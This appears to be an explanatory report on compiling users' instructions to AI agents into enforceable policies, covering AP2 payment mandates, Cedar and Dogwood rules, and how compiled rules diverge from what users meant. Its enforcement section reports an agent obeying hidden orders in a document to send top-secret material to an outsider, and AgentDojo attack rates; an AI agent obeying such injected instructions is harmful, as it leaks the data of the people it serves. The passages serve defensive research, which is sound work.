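# Compiled Policy or Original Instruction: Which Record Governs When an AI Agent Is Audited

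## The two records in an agent audit: the user's words and the compiled policy

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software, such as searching, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. The person sets the task in ordinary language, which is a poor basis for automatic control because two careful readers can interpret the same sentence differently. Many agent systems therefore use software to translate the request into exact rules, and a separate program to check the agent's actions against those rules. This leaves two records of what the user wanted, at least for a while, and they can disagree. Someone auditing a purchase later may have to decide which record counts, and may find that only the rules were kept.

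The *instruction* is the user's exact words to the agent, with as much of the conversation as a reader needs to understand them. The *compiled policy* is the set of machine-checkable rules that software derives from the instruction, such as a spending cap or a list of allowed sellers. The *compiler* is the software that derives these rules, usually a language model with supporting code. The *agent provider* is the company that runs the agent and usually the compiler too. A *divergence* occurs when the instruction and the compiled policy lead to different conclusions about the same action, and the *governing record* is the one that decides the outcome in that case. The *adjudicator* is the card network, arbitrator, court or internal reviewer that rules on the dispute.

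### From the request to the log entry

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for payments that agents make on people's behalf. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, tells the agent to "make sure we're close to the main stage but don't spend more than $1000", and leaves the agent to buy them. Google used a similar example, limited-run tickets, to illustrate purchases made in the buyer's absence when it announced version 0.2 of the protocol, on April 28, 2026 according to PPC Land.

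The user's sentence is the instruction. In many systems the agent then writes a *restatement*, a plain-language account of what it understood, and shows it to the user for approval. For unattended purchases, AP2 requires the agent to restate what it thinks it should buy and the user to confirm with a biometric or similar check. In version 0.1 of AP2, the record that the user signs had a place for this text, called "Prompt Playback". Although the agent writes the restatement, it reads like something the user might have said, and a hurried auditor could easily file it as the user's words. If the agent misunderstood the request, the restatement contains the same misunderstanding, and the user has approved it.

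The compiler turns the request into constraints. A *constraint* is one typed rule in a compiled policy, with a defined way to check it. Anyone who adds a new kind of constraint to AP2 must supply a unique type name, a data format and an evaluation algorithm. For example, AP2's amount-range constraint consists of a currency, a maximum in cents and an optional minimum, and a payment passes if its amount falls within the range.

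Compilers also exist outside payments. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes one in which a language model drafts rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, and two critics check the draft. One critic is deterministic code that catches syntax errors, mismatches with the agent's tools, contradictions and empty rules. The other is a language model that judges whether the rules mean what the source text means. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a comparable service, described in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. An administrator describes in English which tools an agent may call, a model drafts the Cedar rules, and software tests the draft before it takes effect. The process is the same, except that the English comes from an administrator rather than the agent's end user.

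The agent and the compiler may be the same model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is circular, because an attacker who manipulates the prompt could obtain wider authority from the step that is supposed to limit it. One remedy it lists is a readable scope that the user can approve, narrow or reject, though this gives the user more to read.

In payments, the compiled policy is contained in a *mandate*, a signed digital record that authorises an agent to act within stated constraints. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says a mandate starts "open", when it holds the user's constraints, and becomes "closed" once it refers to one specific transaction.

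The next step is the enforcement check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one example, FORGE, in which a monitor outside the agent suspends each sensitive action. The monitor gathers facts about the action, the identity behind it and the earlier events that may have influenced it, then evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission, and a default applies if the rules yield neither. Permitted actions go ahead. When an action is denied, the agent gets an explanation and there is no visible effect outside the system. In AP2, the seller and the payment companies do the checking, and each returns a signed receipt.

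| Record | Who produces it | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user | The agent provider, in the conversation history |
| Restatement | The agent | The agent provider, and recipients of the mandate if it includes the text |
| Compiled policy | The compiler | The agent provider and whoever enforces the policy |
| Mandate | The agent drafts it; the user or the agent provider signs it | The agent, and the sellers and payment companies that check it |
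| Log entry or receipt | Whoever enforces the policy | The enforcing party and the agent provider |

The user's conversation normally stays with the agent provider, while the compiled rules are passed to other systems. The company whose compiler may have made the mistake therefore holds most of the evidence of it.

The link between the user's words and the compiled rules can also be temporary. According to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*, each generated rule comes with the fragment of the original text it was based on, up to 2,000 characters, so that people can verify the translation. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* adds that the service deletes these generated assets after seven days, but the policies that customers create from them are permanent. After that, a customer who saved only the policy still has the rule in force but no longer has the fragment that came with it.

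### Two tickets, four purchases

The ticket request comes from AP2's documents. What follows, the policy and the purchases alike, is invented. Suppose the compiler returns three constraints:

- The seller must be one particular company.
- The order must consist of two tickets for that date, in any seats.
- The total must not exceed $1,000.

The compiler added a seller because the user hadn't named one, and it left out the user's wish to be near the stage. The next example has four purchases, all made promptly and for the right concert.

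Purchase A is a pair of seats near the stage from the named seller for $940. Purchase B is a pair in the back row from the same seller for $360. Purchase C would be a pair near the stage from another seller for $980. Purchase D would be a pair in the back row for $1,150.

Let P be the set of actions that the policy permits, and W the set that the user's words permit.

| | Words permit it (in W) | Words do not permit it (outside W) |
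|---|---|---|
| **Policy permits it (in P)** | A: near the stage, $940 | B: back row, $360 |
| **Policy blocks it (outside P)** | C: near the stage, $980, another seller | D: back row, $1,150 |

The two records diverge in B and C. B leaves the user with seats they did not want, and C leaves them with no tickets. C is harder to find afterwards because the harm is a purchase that never happened. The log may contain a denial, or it may contain nothing, because an agent that can see its limits has no reason to propose the purchase. The gateway that AWS describes also hides from the agent any tool that the policy would always deny, so the model never tries the tool and no refusal enters the log.

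P has a sharp border, because the checking software always returns the same verdict for the same rules and facts. The border of W is vague, because "close" has no fixed distance. The third row is close and the back row is not, but people could disagree about the middle of a large arena, and the answer might depend on the venue, which seats were on sale, or something the user said earlier in the conversation. People could even disagree about whether the $1,000 ceiling, the most exact part of the instruction, includes booking fees. Some purchases therefore clearly comply with W, some clearly violate it, and others are open to dispute. Purchases A to D are all clear cases. Real disputes often will not be, and an adjudicator may then be unable to say whether a divergence exists at all.

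### Three questions an auditor can ask

An auditor reviewing an agent's purchase can check three things, each with different evidence. Checking whether the purchase obeyed the policy requires the policy and a record of the purchase. Checking whether the policy permits exactly the purchases the instruction allows requires the policy and the instruction. Checking whether the purchase followed the instruction requires the instruction and the record of the purchase.

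An auditor whose log holds only the policy and the action can therefore check only whether the agent obeyed the policy. For purchase B, the log would show the permitted seller, two tickets, the right date and a total far below the cap. Every entry would be accurate, and the auditor would have no reason to look further.

The engineering is also strongest on obedience. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent a document with hidden orders to send top-secret material to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent complied in all five trials, but with FORGE enforcing the rules, it never succeeded in sending the material. Five trials with a small model (GPT-4.1-mini) prove little alone, but on AgentDojo, a larger public benchmark of such attacks, adding one of FORGE's policies cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, the policy also cut the share of ordinary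 tasks that the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Strict rules can stop work that the user asked for, as purchase C illustrates.

None of this shows that the policy itself is correct. Palumbo and colleagues write that if a rule omits a condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, also distinguishes enforcing a policy from checking it against the instruction, and calls the check an open research problem. It defines a translation as correct when the text and the policy agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach (P = W in the notation above). The paper argues that nobody can test this directly, because the text is ambiguous, and that any automated judge of the match can give only a probable answer.

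Palumbo and colleagues use two partial tests. *Coverage* checks whether each requirement in the text has at least one rule, and *faithfulness* checks whether each rule has a basis in the text. On the ticket policy, a coverage check should flag that the stage requirement is missing, which lets purchase B through. A faithfulness check should flag the named-seller constraint, which blocks purchase C. Each constraint in this policy narrows what the agent may do, so a missing one makes P too large and a surplus one makes it too small.

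Both tests need the instruction. Checks that examine the rules alone catch less, even when their descriptions sound similar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a check for policies that are "overly permissive" or "overly restrictive", terms that could also describe B and C. Its worked example of excessive permission is a discount rule that accepts any order of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, and so accepts every order. A check for that kind of logical fault would find nothing wrong with the ticket policy, which allows some purchases, blocks others and contains no contradiction.

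A good purchase does not show that the policy matches the user's words either. Purchase A satisfies both, yet P and W differ, and an auditor who sampled only purchases like A would never discover the difference. An audit that relies on the policy log alone assumes that P and W are the same set. If they were, obedience to the policy would be enough to show that the user got what they asked for. The log alone can reveal a failure of enforcement, because if C or D appears there as completed, a purchase that the policy forbids got through.

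An operator can preserve the user's words without a new kind of monitor. While an agent runs, FORGE builds an event graph that includes user requests and other messages, the agent's actions, and their results. An operator who kept that graph with the policy would have the records needed to answer all three questions.

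## How meaning is lost or added when an instruction becomes a policy

The compiler in the ticket example dropped one wish (seats near the stage) and added one limit (a named seller). Compilers can go wrong in other ways, seven of which can be shown with an invented request. Early in a conversation, a user tells her agent that she can't manage stairs. Later she writes, "Book me a quiet hotel near the conference for the three nights, under $600 in all. It has to be refundable, unless it's the conference hotel." The conference runs from Tuesday to Thursday.

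| Kind of divergence | Instruction | Compiled policy | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wish has no matching field | "quiet" | Nothing | The agent books a room above a nightclub |
| A vague word becomes a number | "near the conference" | Within 1 km of the venue | The policy blocks a good hotel 1.1 km away |
| The compiler settles an ambiguity silently | "the three nights" | Arrive Tuesday, leave Friday | She wanted to arrive on Monday evening |
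| The compiler adds a default | Nothing | Four stars or more | The policy blocks a three-star hotel she would have liked |
| An exception disappears | "unless it's the conference hotel" | Refundable rates only | The policy blocks the conference hotel's last room |
| Earlier context is missing | She can't manage stairs | Nothing | The agent books a third-floor room with no lift |
| The world changes after compilation | "the conference" | Fixed dates and a fixed address | The organisers postpone by a week, and the policy permits only the old dates |

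The causes differ. "Quiet" disappears because the compiler has no field for it. A booking system may have a field for step-free access, but a compiler that reads only the latest message will leave it empty. In the last row, the policy was correct when it was compiled, but the dates then changed. Her words still apply because they refer to the conference itself, while the policy contains only a calendar entry and an address. The policy also omits her purpose, so it would still permit the booking if the organisers cancelled the event, when a human assistant would know not to book.

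### Divergences in working compilers

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows rules from an example bank's compliance document next to the code AWS's authoring tool generated from them. The code is in Dogwood, an open-source AWS language. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood rules, unlike Cedar rules, can depend on what the agent has already done.

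One of the bank's rules blocks a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The word "transferred" leaves open whether failed or blocked attempts count. The generated code counts every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap, though it advises authors to state which they mean. Another rule rejects any dispute form that contains a Social Security number. The detection software returns a confidence score, and the policy uses the default threshold of 0.2 because the bank's document doesn't give one. The $2,500 limit on refunds becomes a test that the amount is at most 2500 in whatever unit the refund tool uses, so the limit would be $25 if the tool counted in cents.

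An ambiguity of this kind can considerably change the result of an audit. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a compiler on τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow a company's written policy. The airline's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking. If the agent lists several changes and the customer says yes once, it is unclear whether that yes covers them all. The researchers took 353 actions by an agent that had no enforcement and scored them under both readings. They found that 66.3% of the actions broke the policy if each needed its own yes, compared with 36.8% if one yes covered the whole list. The choice of reading therefore changed the verdict on about a hundred actions.

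Palumbo and colleagues compiled the same airline document and read it in yet another way. Their rule accepts a yes given anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. An auditor who had only one of these policies would have no sign that the document could be read differently.

The airline document also contains an exception that Yu's compiler lost. Passengers with basic economy tickets can't change their flights, but they can change cabin. The booking system uses the same tool for both changes, and the compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic economy ticket. The researchers reviewed a sample of refusals. All 15 that came from this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and the researchers identified at least four of them as wrong. The hand-written rules they used for comparison had the same flaw, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed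 it.

A compiler can even reverse a rule. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. The rule passed every structural check. The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful sessions. Replays, hand-written test cases and review by a second model are all ways to test a compiler before use.

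### Why some loss is unavoidable

Better models should make reversed rules and lost exceptions rarer, but even a flawless compiler will still lose some meaning because it has to write policies in a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no field for noise, requests for "a quiet hotel" and "any hotel" produce the same policy, which is wrong for at least one of the two users. Adding a noise field would fix this case, but people might have other wishes about a hotel that the vocabulary still can't express.

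Vocabularies in real systems are small. For its three τ²-bench domains, Yu's compiler chooses from 34 conditions that people wrote in advance. Dogwood has functions for points in time and intervals but none for days of the week or public holidays, so it can't express a ban on wire transfers at weekends. Vocabularies do grow, and Dogwood's rules can count earlier actions, so they can limit refunds to three an hour.

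*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much instruction text could become fixed rules. The study examined the files that instruct coding agents in 64 popular software projects, and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. About 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or communication style, which a monitor can't check from files and commands. Of the other 1,127, only 26.4% contained everything a rule would need. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project; for example, "run the full test suite" doesn't give the command. The remaining 9.4% depended on details of the current task, such as whether someone had approved a change.

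Multiplying those figures shows that about 300 of the 1,361 statements, or 22%, could become fixed rules from their text alone. Language models did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, the project files are closer to a user's own instructions than an airline's rulebook is.

Additions are unavoidable too, because the checking software has to permit or block every action, including those the user never thought about. Someone who asks for a hotel "near the conference" has probably never decided whether 1.1 km is near, but the policy must either permit or block a hotel at that distance. The policy must also cover missing information. In NOMOS, a rule that requires a condition blocks the action if the relevant fact is absent, while a rule that forbids something lets the action through. The source text seldom covers such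 cases, so the outcome depends on which form the compiler gives the rule.

### When the user leaves the choice to the agent

Some vagueness is deliberate. A user who writes "get my sister something nice for her birthday, you choose" is giving the agent discretion and has no price range or category in mind for the compiler to discover. A policy that allowed only flowers costing between $40 and $60 would be easy to enforce but would take away that discretion.

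"Near the conference" is different, because the user probably has a rough distance in mind, even if she has never put a number on it. If asked how near, she might answer "ten minutes' walk", which would show she was being imprecise, or "up to you", which would show she meant to leave the choice open. A compiler may not be able to tell which she meant from the sentence alone.

When a user delegates a choice to the agent, the right policy may contain little more than a spending cap, if the user gave one. The coverage check looks for a rule behind each requirement in the text, so it could report an omission for "something nice" even though the compiler was right not to write a rule for it.

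Company documents also contain open-ended duties. AWS gives the example of a requirement that agents act in the customer's best financial interest and use sound professional judgment. AWS considers this a real requirement but places it in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations, because it sets no condition on any particular action. The agent is still bound by it, although the compiled policy omits it.

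### How AgentCore splits a document and sets rules aside

AgentCore's authoring tool handles such rules in an explicit step. It takes the policy document and a description of the agent's tools, including each tool's inputs and outputs. According to AWS, it first splits the document into atomic rules, each about a specific tool or group of tools, because a single numbered clause often contains several obligations. It then checks whether Dogwood can express each rule and translates those it can. A deterministic validator checks that the result parses and that every name in it exists in the tool description. If the validator finds errors, the translation step runs again with the errors as input, up to a fixed number of rounds.

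The tool sets aside rules that it can't express. Some impose open-ended duties, and others, such as the weekend ban, fall into gaps in the language. Rules that require changing something, such as "Redact the number before the note is stored," are also set aside because a policy engine can only permit or deny. Limits that span several sessions fail too, because enforcement covers one session at a time. Rewording a cap of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions would not make it enforceable.

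The customer gets back the validated policies, each with the atomic rule it came from, and a separate collection of the rules that the tool set aside. The customer can reword a set-aside rule, enforce it by other means or leave it to human staff. AWS filters the rules before translation so that a rule the policy language can't express doesn't become a policy that passes validation but enforces the wrong thing.

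This makes dropped requirements visible, an advantage over a compiler that omits them silently, but it helps less with the other divergences. The $50,000 transfer rule went through the same process, and the tool assigned a meaning to "transferred" without setting anything aside. Splitting is also risky because an exception in one sentence may qualify a rule in another, as with the airline's cabin changes. AWS warns that validation can't confirm that a policy matches what its author meant, and leaves that judgment to the document's owner. It gives no figures for how often the tool mistranslates a rule.

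### What researchers have measured

Some studies of policy compilers measure fidelity, meaning how well the policy matches the source text. Others measure whether the agent obeyed the policy, or whether it finished its tasks.

The second type includes the results for FORGE, the policy compiler that Palumbo and colleagues first circulated in February 2026 as PCAS. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93% for the original version. For the current version, the researchers translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into Datalog, a logic-based rule language. Across three models, they ran 1,968 trials with enforcement and 1,968 without. Average task success rose with enforcement from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail.

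Badly wrong rules would probably have blocked legitimate work and lowered those scores, so the scores are indirect evidence that the translation was reasonable, though they don't measure its quality. Palumbo and colleagues say a translation can fail by omitting a clause, adding a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstating a condition. Yu and colleagues point out that Palumbo and colleagues give no frequencies for the defects their analysis of the rules identifies.

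In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (EMNLP 2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues measured both how faithfully code followed a written policy and how well the agent performed. Their system links each clause of an airline's policy to the tools it concerns, then writes guard code that runs before each tool. To test the code's fidelity to the policy, they wrote 61 cases by hand for the six tools that change data. The best model's guards passed an average of 82% of the cases when people had linked the clauses to the tools, and 75% when software did the linking too. The guards failed more often in cases where they should have let the action through.

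The researchers then tried the guards on 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something that the policy forbids. With the guards, the agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, even though the automated pipeline's best guards failed a quarter of the fidelity tests. A company that looked only at the agent's results could easily conclude that the translation was sound.

A later fidelity score, on the newer version of the same benchmark, is much higher. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The models and tests differ from Zwerdling's, so the gap between the scores is only a rough guide to progress, and 33 tests can't cover every condition in a long policy.

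*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison with human work. Its system, Policy-to-Tests, turns policy documents into structured rules with fields such as actor, requirement, conditions and exceptions. The researchers ran it on parts of the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the HIPAA rule on medical privacy and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. For each sampled passage, two people extracted the rules independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

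Measured fidelity depends heavily on the level of detail. Coverage of the passages people had marked ranged from 55% for the EU AI Act to 76% for HIPAA. But when Datla and colleagues compared the contents of the fields with what people had written, average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stronger model (GPT-5-mini) and a repair step, similarity reached 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions. A language model produced most of these similarity scores, and a low score can reflect different wording as well as a real error. The researchers describe their rules as closely matching human work, which fits the passage-level results better than the field-level ones.

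One of their clean-up steps removed meaning by merging two duties that their system had extracted from Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The first requires AI providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The second requires providers to make sure that their processing records explain why they needed sensitive data. The system treated the two as duplicates, although a provider could do the analysis and still fail to keep the record.

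Yu and colleagues found that 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for retail (13%) could not work as written. One blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. The counts include repeated versions of the same rules, because the compiler read each document five times. When the researchers switched off all the checks in a separate run, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules were unusable. These checks compare a rule with the available tools but not with the original text, which is why the reversed telecom rule passed them. They test whether a rule can function, which is a precondition for fidelity. The study's main result, a fall in airline violations from 66.3% to 2.6%, measures obedience rather than the fidelity of the compiled rules.

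Omissions seem to be more common than inventions. Zwerdling and colleagues had five models pick out the clauses relevant to each tool. The models missed 17% to 45% of the relevant clauses, while only 12% to 18% of the clauses they picked were wrong. Yu and colleagues cite a similar imbalance in AgentSpec, an earlier rule system whose generated rules for robots and similar agents had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%.

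Any fidelity score also depends on an agreed reading of the text, and agreement can be hard to reach. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge 159 actions that their hand-written checker had already scored. They chose a sample with many suspected violations, and the model and the checker agreed on only about half of the actions. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were factual errors by the model, and 43 came from different readings of the airline and retail rules on customer confirmation.

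### From company documents to one user's request

All these fidelity figures come from company policies, laws and published standards. Experts write these documents, and a company that compiles one has good reason to check the result because the same rules will govern thousands of conversations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used software to help draft 45 rules from three τ²-bench policies and then corrected them by hand, but two of the rules are still stricter than the source. Nobody will check the rules compiled from a single hotel booking request that carefully.

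A two-sentence request from a user has less in it to overlook than a long document. When Zwerdling and colleagues added irrelevant retail rules to the airline document, their best model's score for finding the right clauses fell from 0.80 to 0.65. But a casual request relies far more on things it doesn't state.

A comparison by Yu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They tested two systems, Progent and NOMOS, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, using the same small open model. Progent, from another research group, generates a new policy from each user request, while NOMOS compiled a one-page security policy that Yu and colleagues had written for a bank.

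| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Policy from each request (Progent) | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| Policy from a document (NOMOS) | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, nine exploited the request "pay the bill, like last month". The user never gave an account number, so a policy based on those words could not specify the recipient and would allow the attacker's account as well as the right one. The bank-wide rule blocked payments to the attacker because it allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. In another task, the same rule blocked a legitimate bill payment because the correct account number appeared only on the bill.

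The test covered only 16 user tasks, and the difference between the two systems on ordinary tasks was not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also revised their bank policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. Progent's developers report better results for their own system: the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by only three points. The table measures security and task completion, so only the explanation of the failures bears on fidelity. No figure in this literature review measures how well a compiled policy matches what an individual user meant by a passing request.

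Such requests should produce the same kinds of divergence, though not in the same percentages, since the divergence arises from ambiguous language and limited vocabularies, which users and companies share. Omissions may be rarer in a short request and missing context more common, but no study has yet measured the net effect. Palumbo and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a fixed policy before the agent starts work, and they call the verified generation of policies for individual tasks an open problem.

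Mistakes in one-off policies are also harder to notice. If a company's compiled rulebook wrongly blocks cabin upgrades, the refusals accumulate until someone investigates. A policy for one hotel booking expires with the booking, and the user may blame a bad result on the agent's poor taste or a lack of better rooms. Only the agent provider can see that the same compiler has compiled "near" wrongly for thousands of other people.

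## What payment mandates record of the user's instruction

An agent gives its payment mandates to sellers and payment companies, which may still have copies after the agent provider has deleted the conversation. In a dispute, a mandate could be the only record of the user's wishes held outside the agent provider. Google announced the first version of AP2 (v0.1) in September 2025, and its mandates could include a paraphrase of the user's request. Version 0.2, from April 2026, replaced the paraphrase with typed constraints. Neither version has a field reserved for the instruction itself.

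### The signed paraphrase in AP2 v0.1

Version 0.1 has three kinds of mandate. A Cart Mandate lists the exact goods and price for a user who is present to approve them. An Intent Mandate authorises a purchase in the user's absence. A Payment Mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

AP2's Intent Mandate includes a paraphrase of the user's instruction, called the "Prompt Playback". The user signs the mandate, usually with a key stored on their own device, and the agent sends it to the seller. The signature is good evidence that the user accepted the paraphrase, but it doesn't show what the user originally typed.

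In the software, the paraphrase goes into a field called `natural_language_description`. AP2 published this example of a complete Intent Mandate:

| What the field sets | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Whether the user must confirm the final cart | No |
| The description in natural language | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" |
| Which sellers the agent may use | Any |
| Which product codes it may buy | Any |
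| Whether the goods must be refundable | Yes |
| When the mandate expires | September 16, 2025, 15:00 UTC |

Apart from the refund condition and the expiry time, every limit on this purchase is in the sentence about shoes.

The agent may have copied that sentence from the user, or it may have summarized three paragraphs the user wrote about a wedding. The format has no marker to distinguish a quotation from a summary. The mandate also lacks context that the sentence depends on, so someone who has only this record can't find out what "my size" is.

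*mandate.rs*, a third-party version of these data types in the Rust programming language, has the same six fields. None of them is for a price, and only the description and the expiry time are mandatory, so software could check little of the mandate.

A condition can also be lost through a spelling mismatch. AP2's published example spells the refund field `required_refundability`, but the protocol's Python code spells it `requires_refundability`. A comment in *mandate.rs* notes the difference and says the Rust software ignores the unfamiliar spelling without giving an error message. A developer who copied the official example would therefore lose the refund condition. The sentence about shoes wouldn't reveal the loss, because it doesn't mention refunds.

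Sellers had to interpret the text too. In a longer version of AP2's ticket example, the user names a seller, sets a budget of $1,000 and asks to be as close to the main stage as possible. The seller finds three seating options that fit. AP2 lets the seller either bring the user back to choose one and sign a Cart Mandate for those exact seats, or supply the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. The cheapest tickets are unlikely to be the closest, so the seller's interpretation of the request could determine where the user sits.

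This part of v0.1 was mostly a design for future releases. The v0.1 roadmap covered purchases made with the user present and deferred unattended ones.

### Why the sample agent left out the price

*An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol) (2025)* (ArthurChiao, 2025) reproduces the prompt for a sample shopping agent that Google published with the protocol. The agent helps the user draw up an Intent Mandate. It must leave the user's price guidance out of the mandate, a rule the prompt repeats for the mandate's description, and use the price preference only to filter the products it recommends. The agent must also warn the user that the seller will receive the details in the mandate.

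The prompt doesn't give a reason for the ban, but the warning suggests one. A seller who knows a buyer's limit can charge up to it. AP2 describes a sale that works this way. A shopper wants a jacket in green, which is out of stock, and tells the agent they would pay up to 20% more for it. The agent puts this in a signed Intent Mandate, and the seller's agent responds with a higher-priced offer. AP2 presents this as a benefit, since there would otherwise have been no sale. But someone who only wants to spend no more than $1,000 on tickets gains nothing by telling the seller.

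Withholding the price from the seller also kept it out of the signed record. In ArthurChiao's run of the sample, the mandate described the item the user wanted as "espresso coffee maker", and the seller's agent offered machines at $89.99, $249 and $599.99. The omission did no harm there because the user was present to choose. If an agent followed the same prompt before an unattended purchase, the user's budget would exist only in the conversation.

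The sample prompt also lets the agent make reasonable assumptions about the criteria, on the grounds that the user will see the mandate before confirming it. Some of the criteria a user signs may therefore have come from the agent.

### Typed constraints in v0.2

Version 0.2 separates the goods from the money. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the payment companies. Before an unattended purchase, the user approves an open mandate of each kind. AP2 defines ten types of constraint for them:

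| Mandate | Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The sellers the agent may buy from |
| Checkout | Line items | The acceptable products, by code, and the quantity |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Payment | Amount range | The size of a payment |
| Payment | Budget | The total across repeated payments |
| Payment | Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate |
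| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | The cards or accounts it may use |
| Payment | Allowed payment initiation providers | The companies that may start a bank payment |
| Payment | Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates |
| Payment | Reference | The Checkout Mandate that the payment belongs to |

Deterministic code has to check all of these, so no seller needs to decide what "cool" means. The split also deals with the price problem, because the spending limit is now in the signed Payment Mandate, which the seller doesn't normally receive. The protection is weaker when the seller processes its own payments, as AP2 allows.

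The ticket request shows what the ten types can express. The seller in the last row is the one the compiler added in the original example.

| The user's words | Closest constraint in v0.2 |
|---|---|
| "2 tickets" | Line items, with a quantity of 2 |
| "to this concert" | Line items, with a list of ticket codes |
| "as soon as they become available" | None; an execution date can only set a window |
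| "close to the main stage" | None; the agent can list only the codes of seats it considers close |
| "don't spend more than $1000" | Amount range, with a maximum of 100,000 cents |
| Nothing | Allowed merchants and allowed payees, each with one company |

A careful compiler could get the user near the stage by listing only the ticket codes for the front blocks. The mandate would then record the codes the compiler judged close enough, but not the word in the user's instruction that it was interpreting. The compiler can list the codes only if the seller has already published them, which may not be the case for tickets that aren't on sale yet. Constraints are optional, so the agent could leave the choice of ticket open. AP2 also lets a seller bring the user back in when a request isn't for a specific product.

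Someone could define an eleventh constraint, such as a maximum distance from the stage, but checking software must reject any constraint it doesn't recognise. Until sellers supported it, the new constraint would stop purchases or send them back to the user for approval.

Constraints in a mandate need unambiguous definitions. For line items, AP2 suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, a standard method for matching supply to demand. R is the total quantity the mandate requires, C is the total quantity in the order, and F is the largest number of ordered items that can be matched to requirements, counting each item once. The order passes if F = R = C. If the mandate requires two tickets, an order for three acceptable tickets fails because R = 2 and C = 3.

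Suppose the mandate accepts tickets in block A or block B, and the order contains one of each. All three numbers equal 2, so the order passes, even though the couple would sit apart. But according to AP2's description of the list of acceptable items, "one and only one must be present", which seems to rule out a mixed pair. Two sellers could both follow the documentation and disagree about whether the order is valid.

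The amount range has a similar fault. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. A compiler that copied the example's format would write the user's $1,000 limit as 1000.00, and software that followed the definition would read it as $10. The definition of the budget constraint doesn't specify whether the figure is in dollars or cents.

### The user's words have no field

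Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent is still expected to work out what the user wants before it assembles the mandates, but how it does so is explicitly out of scope. The whole translation from instruction to policy happens in that step, so a developer could follow every rule in v0.2 and still use a compiler that drops half of each request.

The mandate schemas define no field for the user's instruction or for a restatement of it. An open mandate has a type, a list of constraints and the agent's public key, along with optional details such as an expiry time. The closed mandates add the seller's signed order, the payee, the amount and the payment method. The user still approves a restatement before an unattended purchase, but the mandates no longer record it.

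This fits AP2's stated aim of protecting the content of users' prompts. But AP2 allows a mandate to include other properties, so a developer could add the user's words or a commitment to them.

AP2 also does not specify how long anyone must keep the evidence or how an adjudicator should obtain it. Its documentation recommends an automated way to fetch a Checkout Mandate from the agent or the seller, but leaves the details to a later version. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has taken over work on the specification. Google's tutorial *Secure Agent Commerce with AP2 and UCP* still uses AP2 v0.2 alongside an August 2026 release of a companion shopping protocol.

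### What the user sees before signing

Version 0.2 of AP2 requires a *trusted surface*, a screen that shows the user the contents of the mandate, obtains their consent and creates the signed mandate. A language model may not run this screen, because AP2 treats every model as a potential attacker. The suggested options are a fixed part of the shopping app, a wallet, a bank's app, a browser or the phone's operating system.

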